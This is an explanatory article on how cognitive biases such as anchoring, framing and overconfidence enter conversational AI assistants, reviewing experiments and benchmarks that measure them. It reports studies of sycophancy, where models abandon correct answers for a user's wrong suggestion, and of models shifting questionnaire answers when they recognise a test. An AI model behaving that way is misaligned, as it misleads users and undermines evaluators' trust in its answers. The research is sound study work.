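# How cognitive biases in users, developers and model outputs affect conversational AI assistants

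## What cognitive biases are and where they enter a conversational assistant

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as the laws of probability or consistency between equivalent questions. Psychologists have catalogued these biases in people for more than half a century. A conversational AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a language model trained to converse and help, its instructions and its interface. A language model is a program that writes by predicting what text comes next. People write most of the text the model learns from, decide what counts as a good answer, judge its answers and type the questions. Human errors of judgement can therefore enter its replies at several points, and the replies also show systematic errors of their own.

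In an invented example, a user preparing a pub quiz writes that the Nile must be about 4,500 kilometres long and asks whether that is right. The assistant replies that this is close, and that the Nile is 4,900 kilometres long. The usual figure is about 6,650 kilometres. The user's guess pulled the assistant's figure down, and because the assistant expressed no doubt, the user had no reason to look it up. Months earlier, the developer had chosen between two versions of the model and released the one whose answers test readers liked better. That version also agreed more readily and hedged less.

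Whether this is bias or a plain mistake depends on the pattern across many such exchanges. If a thousand users asked about the Nile and the replies scattered evenly around 6,650, the assistant would be inaccurate but unbiased. If the replies were too low whenever the user guessed low, it would be biased. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy between an average judgement and a true value or norm.

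The norm can be a rule for reasoning rather than the right answer. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people read short personality sketches, supposedly of professionals picked at random from a group of 100. Some readers were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, which fixes how evidence should change a probability, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high for the first set of readers. Both sets gave essentially the same probabilities, so at least one set was wrong, and we can tell this without knowing which sketches described engineers.

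In everyday talk about AI, "bias" usually means prejudice, the worse treatment of people because of their sex, race or some other group. Cognitive bias is a different fault. An assistant that suggests lower salaries to women may not have the cognitive bias of letting irrelevant numbers skew its estimates, which would affect all users. The two kinds of bias overlap, though. Tversky and Kahneman's readers took a shy, tidy man called Steve for a librarian because he fitted the stereotype, ignoring how many more farmers there are. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) includes stereotyping and in-group bias, along with anchoring, among the biases it tests for in language models. The terms are unsettled enough that Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) gave a conference tutorial, *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, to clarify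 them between psychologists and language researchers.

### The main biases and their classic experiments

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards an earlier number or suggestion, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap. An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. School students had five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, which is 40,320. Their median estimate was 2,250, while students who saw the same product written from 1 upwards gave a median of 512.

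Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds actual accuracy. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that researchers used the word for three separate things. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three is overestimating. If she thinks she came top when half the class beat her, that is overplacement. Overprecision is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. For example, people asked for the length of the Nile may give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, but such ranges contain it less than half the time.

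These faults don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own score but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their score but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain both patterns by people's limited information, without assuming vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both guesses shift towards what they expected beforehand, and the guess about others shifts more. For example, if everyone scores 9 on an easy quiz, someone who had expected 5 might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the rest. She would then be underestimating her own score while still believing she did better than the others.

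Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Tversky and Kahneman reported that, in most studies, ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time missed it about 30% of the time. Calibration also depends on how the question is asked. When one group named a value for each quantity that they thought the true value had only a 10% chance of lying beyond, they were overconfident. A second group, asked to judge the odds that the true value lay beyond those same values, was too cautious.

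The false consensus effect is overestimating how many other people share one's own choice or view. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk round campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Those who agreed guessed that 62% of their peers would too, while those who refused guessed that 33% would. With the results for both boards pooled, 60% agreed, so the refusers' guesses were much further off. Ross and colleagues defined the effect in relative terms, as a gap between the guesses of people who choose differently. It is disputed whether such a gap is always a mistake.

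Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspects "going up in twos" and tries 8, 10, 12 is told that it fits, as is every other set that goes up in twos. To discover that the guess is wrong, the student has to try a set such as 1, 2, 3, which fits the rule but not the guess. The six students whose first announced rule was correct had tried eight sets on average, while the 22 whose first was wrong had tried fewer than four.

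Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or validate the user regardless of merit. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how it chose the model's character. Anthropic rejected having the model adopt the user's views, calling this "pandering and insincere". In the Nile exchange, sycophancy and anchoring would produce the same low figure. The two can be distinguished when the number isn't anyone's opinion. If 4,500 appears only as the price of the user's flight, it can still anchor the reply, but it gives the assistant no opinion to agree with.

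### The dispute over whether biases are errors

Tversky and Kahneman called the mental shortcuts behind these effects heuristics and described them as generally quite useful. They compared these shortcuts to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which mostly works but leads to errors in poor visibility.

Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, goes much further. He accuses the field of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic error where there is only random error or no verifiable error, and he denies that a statistical principle is automatically the right norm for every situation. His best evidence concerns how statistics are presented. Only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer when they were given the figures as conditional probabilities. After a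 short lesson in restating the figures as counts of people, 87% could, so the error is probably not a built-in illusion. He also finds almost no evidence that the alleged biases harm people's finances, health or happiness, but grants that this does not prove they are harmless.

Gigerenzer describes *The rationality wars* (2024) as the view of a contestant. In it, he adds that Leonard Savage, who gave expected-utility theory its axioms, meant the theory for "small worlds" where every possible outcome is known. He also reports that some well-known findings failed to replicate, including an early study by Tversky and Kahneman on how often letters occur. However, Collins notes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the two camps' 1996 exchange bears on only two of the 12 biases in the 1974 article.

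*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* offers a more specific defence of anchoring. It models how people would estimate numbers if they made the best use of limited time and mental effort. Each adjustment away from the starting number takes time and effort, so a sensible estimator stops before reaching the best possible answer. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues tested this in two experiments that varied the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher, whether the anchor was their own or the experimenter's. This seems to conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. Perhaps the results differ because the later experiments controlled what people knew, so extra effort could improve accuracy, whereas a reward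 is little help to someone who has no idea how many African countries are in the United Nations.

Whether an assistant's response counts as an error depends on the standard used to judge it. If a user mentions that a builder quoted 40,000 for the kitchen, that quote is evidence, and moving an estimate towards it may improve the estimate. Moving the estimate towards a number from a wheel of fortune is an error, because that number has no bearing on the price. The defence that shortcuts are reasonable when time is scarce does not automatically apply to models. A person with five seconds to answer and a model running in a data centre work under different limits, so somebody would have to show that stopping early saves the model a worthwhile amount of time or computation.

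### How developers make an assistant, and whose biases enter where

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network on an enormous body of text, much of it written by people, to predict the next fragment. The trained network can continue a text in almost any manner, including that of people who overclaim or assume that everyone agrees with them. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its models to behave, that it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because Claude was trained on human text.

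Fine-tuning on example conversations then turns the text predictor into something that answers questions. Next, raters, who may be people or models, judge answers to train or grade the assistant, typically by comparing two answers to the same question. The developer trains a reward model on their choices, then uses its scores in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. TDWI (2026), a trade publication on data and AI, describes the version in which a model compares the answers, guided by written principles. In a 2023 post also called *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic reported training a model this way with no human data on harmlessness. Replacing the human rater removes the effects of fatigue and mood, but human judgement still influences the ratings, because people wrote the principles and much of the text that the rating model learned from.

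Once the assistant is deployed, the developer adds instructions to the start of every conversation, such as to be brief or sound warm. The model generates each reply from those instructions and the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers.

| Stage | What shapes the model | Biases that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A large body of text | Writers' habits of judgement; developers' choice of texts |
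| Fine-tuning | Example conversations | The example writers' overconfidence; developers' idea of a good answer |
| Preference training | Raters' choices, through the reward model | Raters' liking for firm answers or for their own opinions |
| Instructions | The developer's standing text | Developers' belief that users want what they themselves want |
| Conversation | The user's messages and the model's earlier replies | Users' guesses and one-sided questions; the model's own first mistake |

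Developers are involved at nearly every stage, and the same few people's judgement can enter more than once. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how Anthropic uses its constitution both in supervised learning, where the model imitates examples, and in reinforcement learning. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training on model-written documents about the constitution, made to resemble ordinary pretraining text, improved Claude's behaviour and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In the constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in the model.

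Researchers have tested how much each training stage contributes to these biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found three biases to be stronger in instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4, so the later stages seemed responsible. A 2025 study by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky complicates that. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own example data and on the other's, using three random seeds, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data.

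Fine-tuning still changed individual biases substantially, and in opposite directions. Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. On one test of it, scored from −1 to 1, the original fine-tuning moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. Both models are small by current standards. The swap also involved example data, so the result doesn't show how much raters' preferences add.

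### What it means for a model to have a bias

A model has an anchoring bias if its answers shift in a consistent direction when a question includes an irrelevant number. The term describes only the model's outputs. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people show this shift because they start from the number, adjust and stop too soon. A model could show the same shift without this process, because its training text contains many estimates close to a number mentioned just before. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish the measured pattern, which they call "observed bias", from "latent bias" inside the model, which they treat as a hypothesis. Anthropic writes that Claude may be humanlike in many ways but is not a human, and that its reports about its own workings may not be accurate, so asking an assistant why it chose a figure does not settle which process produced it. A remedy that helps people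 by changing how they reach an estimate, such as telling them to keep adjusting, may do nothing for a model that reaches the same wrong number in a different way.

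## Measuring cognitive bias in an assistant's answers

In a paired-prompt test, the tester asks a model the same question with and without a feature that should not affect the answer, then compares the responses. The tester often does not need to know the right answer. In an example from Itzhak and colleagues, a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. The two rates are equivalent, so the preference is an error however good the treatment is.

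### One test from prompt to score

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) presents 30,000 paired tests built around the decisions of imaginary managers. In the control version of one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The options range from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version adds only a preliminary question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two versions in separate conversations, so neither answer can affect the other. It reasons freely each time, and a second prompt then extracts the option it chose.

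The two answers give one score:

m = k(|d1| − |d2|) / max(|d1|, |d2|)

Here d1 and d2 are the distances of the control answer and the treatment answer from their reference values. The tester sets k to +1 or −1 so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people show. Suppose the reference value for both answers is the anchor, 87, and the model picks 40% in the control version and 60% in the treatment version. The distances are 47 and 27, k is +1, and the score is (47 − 27)/47, or 0.43. Picking 40% both times would score 0. Dropping from 40% to 20% after seeing the anchor would score −0.30, a shift in the direction opposite to people's.

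In most of the tests the reference values are zero, so the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as 0.5, while a rise from 80% to 90% counts as only 0.11. A model's average score therefore depends partly on whether its answers tend to lie at the low or the high end of the scale.

A program generated the 87, so the number carries no information about the right budget, but the prompt doesn't show where it came from. People seldom ask "more than 87%?" unless 87% is a serious possibility, so a higher answer may be a sensible inference from the question.

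### What the large surveys found

Malberg and colleagues ranked 188 known cognitive biases by how often management research mentions them and kept the 30 most discussed that they could test. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the details five times for each of 200 scenarios. The researchers checked 300 of these tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result. They ran the full set on 20 models from eight developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1, all now superseded.

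Every model showed significant bias on at least some of the tests, mostly in the same direction as humans. Information bias (wanting more information even when it cannot change the decision) had the highest average score, 0.54. Framing (responding differently to the same facts in different words), in-group bias and survivorship bias (learning only from successes) each averaged 0.41. Anchoring averaged 0.39, and loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) averaged 0.33.

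The models showed strong reversals of two biases. Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are, and the disposition effect is people's tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. In both cases the models leaned towards change.

The averages hide large differences between models. On loss aversion, Claude 3 Haiku scored about 0 and WizardLM-2 8x22B scored 0.73. Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's bias and its size or general ability. A low score is also not always a good sign, since the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, seemed surprisingly unbiased but failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests.

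Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. They made 25 variants of each scenario by filling in different specifics, and wrote each variant at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with background facts and advice to be objective. This produced about 2.9 million responses from 45 models. The scenarios had no control version, and the researchers counted how often a model gave the answer they had classed as biased. Averaged over all models and levels of detail, the shares were as follows.

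| Bias | Example of an answer that counts as biased | Share of biased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Of an electrician and a therapist, taking the one in smart clothes for the therapist | 53% |
| Framing | Choosing a surgeon with an 83% success rate over one with an 11% mortality rate | 47% |
| Overattribution | Rejecting an irritable job candidate without asking whether something is wrong | 43% |
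| Prospect theory | Taking a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average | 40% |
| Interpretation | Deciding that strangers' ambiguous laughter is a good or a bad sign | 39% |
| Anchoring | Putting Florida's population in the hundreds of thousands after reading that 130,000 people travelled on its interstates | 37% |
| Availability | Calling driving safer than flying after hearing about an emergency landing | 17% |
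| Confirmation | Asking for flu medicine on a hunch after a doctor mentions possible signs of strep | 12% |

Some of these answers are plainly wrong. The surgeon with an 11% mortality rate has an 89% success rate and is the better choice. But the standard used for the bias with the highest share is doubtful. In the example, the only clue to which person is the electrician and which is the therapist is that one wears overalls and boots and the other wears smart clothes. Electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so by Bayes' rule the person in smart clothes is probably the therapist. Knipper and colleagues wanted the model to answer that either person was equally likely to be the therapist. The coin example has a similar problem, since someone who values certainty can take the sure 100 coins without contradicting themselves.

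Without a control version, it is also hard to distinguish bias from ignorance. A model that doesn't know Florida's population might guess too low even without an anchor. Larger models know more, which may be why Knipper and colleagues found an effect of model size and Malberg and colleagues found none. The cleanest comparison is within the Qwen2.5 family. The smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), gave biased answers 57% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter version did so 31% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version did no better.

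Knipper and colleagues say that larger models reduce bias by up to 39.5%. That figure matches the gap between the least and most biased models in their survey, o4-mini at 17.8% and the smallest Qwen2.5 at 57.3%, but these two models differ in much more than size. All the models in the survey have since been superseded.

More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. The share of answers showing availability bias fell from 28% with the barest prompts to 13% with the second most detailed. But overattribution rose from 33% to 48% at the middle level of detail. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the misleading parts of the story. They also advise users to ask "How much should I get?" rather than "Do I need more than X?", which removes the anchor.

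### Whether reasoning models do better

Knipper and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are less prone to framing bias. On framing, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers 18% of the time, against 40% for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers saw no comparable improvement on the other biases. One might expect reasoning to reduce bias because many psychologists attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgement that slower thought can correct.

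Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the idea more directly with 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items, five for each of six biases. He compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions from four model families: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each model answered each version of an item ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls. All except the DeepSeek models are newer than those in the two surveys, but all four developers have since released stronger models. Kraishan divided each shift by the length of the answer scale, so his scores can't be compared directly with Malberg and colleagues'.

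The reasoning models were no less biased. They scored 0.03 higher on average, a difference that could be chance. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either, but the experiment tested only modest amounts. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens, or fragments of words, whatever limit Kraishan set, and no model averaged much more than 1,600 at any setting. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that work on a problem for hours.

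Surprisingly, anchoring, at 0.16, was the only bias that ran in the human direction. Framing was reliably reversed, at −0.34, although Malberg and colleagues had found it strongly positive with the same benchmark. Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing course of action because of what one has already put in), confirmation bias and loss aversion also had negative scores in all seven models, but five items each were too few to establish a reversal. Availability was close to zero. A reversed effect is still a bias by the standard of consistency, because the irrelevant wording still changes the answer.

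Kraishan suggests that training models to give "rational" answers has made them overcorrect. He argues that chance in the selection of items would not produce an effect in the same direction in every model. But all seven models answered the same five framing items and were scored by the same rules, so a quirk in the items or the rules could affect every model's results. The framing result needs repeating with more items before anyone relies on it.

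A change in loss aversion has better support. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, without special instructions, reasoning models tend to choose the option with the highest expected gain and show only weak loss aversion. An auditor working from the list of human biases might therefore look for excessive fear of losses and miss an assistant that gives too little weight to a client's wish for safety.

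### Whether the biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning

Developers may struggle to remove a bias that comes from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data of OLMo and T5, then used each resulting model's 32 bias scores to measure how well the models formed groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means tighter and better separated groups, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping.

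Pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning, but even models with the same pretraining formed only loose groups. Scores also varied by chance. Retraining a model with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples and some starting values, could turn a near-zero bias score into a substantial one. When the researchers averaged three seeds and compared the results with the originally released models, the scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. To save money, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which might have understated the effect of fine-tuning. However, pretraining also mattered more in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full.

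Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They compared five models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They gave each one multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong suggestion, a distracting fact or a set of wrongly answered examples, and counted the questions on which the cue changed a right answer to the wrong one it suggested. Llama 3.1 8B switched on 11 questions before this training and about 5,950 after it. In three other model families, the untuned model switched less than 4% as often as the tuned one.

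The exception was Qwen2.5, which switched 5,580 times before tuning and about 3,680 after. Its developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it, so it may have picked up assistant-like habits early. Gupta and colleagues could not test that explanation. Their use of counts also weakens the comparison, because a model that gets fewer of the plain questions right has fewer right answers to lose. Part of the gap may therefore reflect an untuned model's difficulty with questions in a chat format. But the researchers also looked at the models' internal activity, and in the untuned models they found only a faint trace of the difference between giving in to a cue and resisting it.

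The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Itzhak and colleagues grouped only fine-tuned models, so their grouping could show why biases differ between assistants, but not whether the biases would appear without fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues examined that second question for biases that depend on following a cue. Pretraining may determine which biases a model is prone to, while later training makes the model responsive enough to the prompt for them to appear. This explanation also fits the earlier finding in *Instructed to Bias* that three biases were stronger after instruction tuning.

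Social stereotypes seem to depend less on the later stages of training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 snapshots of models in training. In one model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then changed little, even after fine-tuning. The researchers link these preferences to how often words occur together in the training text. A model can learn to associate "Italy" with "lazy" from text alone, but to give way to a user's suggestion, it must treat part of the text as coming from a user.

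Pretraining affects the later stages of training. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the choice of starting model had a lasting effect on which values the reward model favoured.

### Memorised tests and recognised questionnaires

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability (whether it gives consistent results) and its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that a test can be reliable without being valid. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a test calibrated on people may not be valid for models. This objection is strongest for personality questionnaires, whose scores mean little except by comparison with other people's.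 It applies less to paired-prompt tests, because inconsistency is a fault in any adviser, but the tester still has to show that the irrelevant feature that differs between the prompts caused the inconsistency.

Memorisation could also explain a model's correct answers. In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The puzzle and its solution appear all over the internet, so a model can answer correctly without reasoning. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes an experiment that replaced Linda with a woman in a colourful coat reading in a café, and asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5 did worse on this version than people did.

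*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how GPT-3 made human-like intuitive mistakes on tests such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of trick questions, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided these mistakes. The newer models may have reasoned better, or their training data may have included more discussions of the answers. *Machine Psychology* (2023) criticises many studies for copying their prompts unchanged from psychology papers.

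One remedy is to write new tests as needed. Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, started with 16 pairs of software-engineering dilemmas and had models generate about 2,400 more. They translated each version of a dilemma into a logic program and kept a pair only if both programs reached the same decision in the same number of steps, so any change in a model's answer had to come from the wording. The GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models they tested changed their answers in 5.9% of anchoring pairs and 35.3% of hindsight pairs, which test whether knowing the outcome affects the judgement of an earlier decision. For most of the biases, the rate rose with the number of reasoning steps.

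Anchoring was the weakest bias here, but Malberg and colleagues found it to be one of the stronger ones, and Kraishan found it to be the only human-like one. Anchoring also means different things in different tests. For software engineers, it typically means sticking to a first design, which need not involve a number. A claim that models are "prone to anchoring" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

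Models can also recognise a questionnaire and its scoring rules. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, blanked out the key word in items from four well-known questionnaires on personality, values and morality. GPT-5 supplied the right word 79% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%. When asked for answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.1 points, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7. This shows that a model can steer its score when told to, but not that it does so unprompted.

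Other experiments suggest that models do shift their answers unprompted. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from as few as five questions with over 90% accuracy. When a model answered 20 questions in a row instead of one at a time, its answers became more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Aadesh Salecha, one of the researchers, compared the shift to an average person reaching the 90th percentile for extroversion. Rewording and shuffling the questions did not reduce the shift, so the models were probably not just reciting memorised answers. Reversing the questions, so that a high score was bad, reduced it a little.

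*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) reports a similar shift on medical questionnaires. O'Malley asked four OpenAI models, now superseded, to answer as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers indicated better health when the model saw all the questions together. GPT-4o mini's average score on an anxiety scale with a maximum of 21 fell from 15.8 to 7.7.

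The average on this scale in a large German survey was about 3, and showing the models the whole questionnaire brought their answers closer to those of the public they were meant to imitate. The answers are therefore not clear evidence that the models were hiding something. O'Malley also notes that a model given a single question may pick a middle option, although that does not explain the answers about alcohol.

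A model that recognises a framing problem might give the textbook answer but still be swayed by framing in an ordinary conversation, much as a model that suspects a safety test might behave better during it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a remedy for a similar problem in personality questionnaires, which is to make the model choose between two equally flattering statements. The nearest equivalent for bias tests is to hide the test inside an ordinary request.

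### The order of options, wording and conversation

Models often favour an option because of its position in a list. *CogBias* (2026) gives the example of a model whose preference between two products depends on which one comes first. Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, found that order explained some effects earlier researchers had attributed to a preference for common words. If both versions of a paired test list the options in the same order, a steady preference for one position largely cancels out. Malberg and colleagues also reversed the order in a random half of their tests. If a tester only counts biased answers, a model that favours the first option will look biased whenever the biased answer comes first, unless the tester shuffles the options.

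Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers as much as the bias being tested. Results varied so much across Kraishan's five loss-aversion items that the plausible range for the average ran from −0.91 to slightly above zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends writing several versions of an item with the same meaning but different wording. If a model does much better on the familiar wording, it is probably retrieving an answer from its training text.

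Most of these tests also use a single question and answer, whereas people usually talk to an assistant over several turns. Some researchers have begun to test longer exchanges. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) examines how a biased message from the user affects the model's choices. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues put the biasing sentence either in the question or in a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider.

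Earlier turns in a conversation can have a very large effect on an assistant's answers. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, the prompt presented a wrong answer as the assistant's own earlier reply. OLMo 2 then repeated the wrong answer on 99% of the questions it would otherwise have got right. A model could therefore do well on every test that asks one question at a time and still repeat its first mistake for the rest of a conversation.

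## Anchoring on numbers in the conversation

People who ask an assistant for an estimate often mention a number first, such as a budget, a quote or last year's price. The anchoring index measures how far such a number moves the reply. The tester asks the same question many times after a high number and many times after a low one, then compares the gap between the typical estimates with the gap between the anchors:

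index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In an invented example, users ask what salary to request for an office job. Some mention that they have just been to a concert with a crowd of 60,000, and others mention a crowd of 20,000. If the assistant's median suggestion is £44,000 in the first group and £36,000 in the second, the index is 8,000/40,000, or 0.2. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. A negative index means that the estimates moved in the opposite direction.

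In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the anchoring index was (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives a typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6.

### How strongly models anchor

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 100 questions, most of them with a model's help, and put them to 11 models. Sixty questions used the classic two steps. The model first said, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimated the number. The other 40 mentioned an unrelated number ("The slot machine stopped on 114") before asking for an estimate, such as the weight of a pelican. The researchers usually asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly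 and the index was above 0.4.

By these rules, each model showed anchoring on between 22% and 61% of the questions. The average index on the two-step questions ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, with GPT-4o at 0.34. Unrelated numbers had much less effect on the larger models, changing GPT-4o's answers enough to count as anchoring on 13% of the questions and Qwen3-235B's on 5%.

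These figures may overstate the problem. Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of the index, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor counted as much as one that moved towards it. For the unrelated numbers, they measured how far the answer changed in either direction, so a model whose answers vary widely between attempts would score highly even if the anchor did nothing. This may partly explain why the smallest models did worst.

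Other tests of models from the same period found weaker effects. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) had five models set the launch price of a smartwatch, 20 times with a high anchor and 20 times with a low one. The anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar gave the same price every time, whichever anchor they were given. But the experiment used only one question, and 20 identical replies to it are little better evidence than one.

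All these models are now out of date. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer ones on 50 factual questions, with anchors at one and a half times the true value and at two thirds of it. The prompt described each anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, so it practically repeated the anchor. (Jhang calculated the index on logarithms, which puts the two anchors at equal distances from the truth.)

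The result also depends heavily on how the tester sets up the experiment. Vaccaro combined nine models with five questions, three sets of standing instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor and two rules for handling outliers. The 2,430 combinations gave indices from below 0 to above 1. Vaccaro points out that one researcher could pick three models from different companies and report robust human-like anchoring, while another could make equally defensible choices and report none. She offers this as an illustration, not a survey of anchoring, and recommends that researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, as Jhang did.

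### Knowledge and confidence

What a model has already learned explains much of this variation. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports tests of gpt-oss-120b on two kinds of question. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly 0, because the model gave the answer it had learned. On questions about invented quantities, which it could not have learned, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01. Naming the experiment in the prompt did not weaken the effect. People more often fall in between, since they tend to know something about the quantity and still give the anchor some weight.

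Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident of a wrong answer, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when their answers are accurate. The effect also depended on post-training, the stages after pretraining. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which summarises these findings, treats anchoring as a lack of robustness that depends on how strongly the model favours its current answer. This kind of confidence is a property of the model's probabilities and can differ from the confidence the assistant expresses in words.

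A low index therefore doesn't guarantee good estimates. Training a model only to resist anchors might work by making it more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

Models' prior knowledge also limits what the newest results can show. Jhang took more than half of the questions from a set that Huang and colleagues had chosen in 2025 partly because models could not answer them accurately. In a trial round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered too accurately for a formal test of anchoring, so Jhang reported their results only descriptively. A random number that does not affect a model's answer about a fact it has learned may still shift its estimate of what a used car should cost. Many of the estimates people want from an assistant likewise have no answer to look up.

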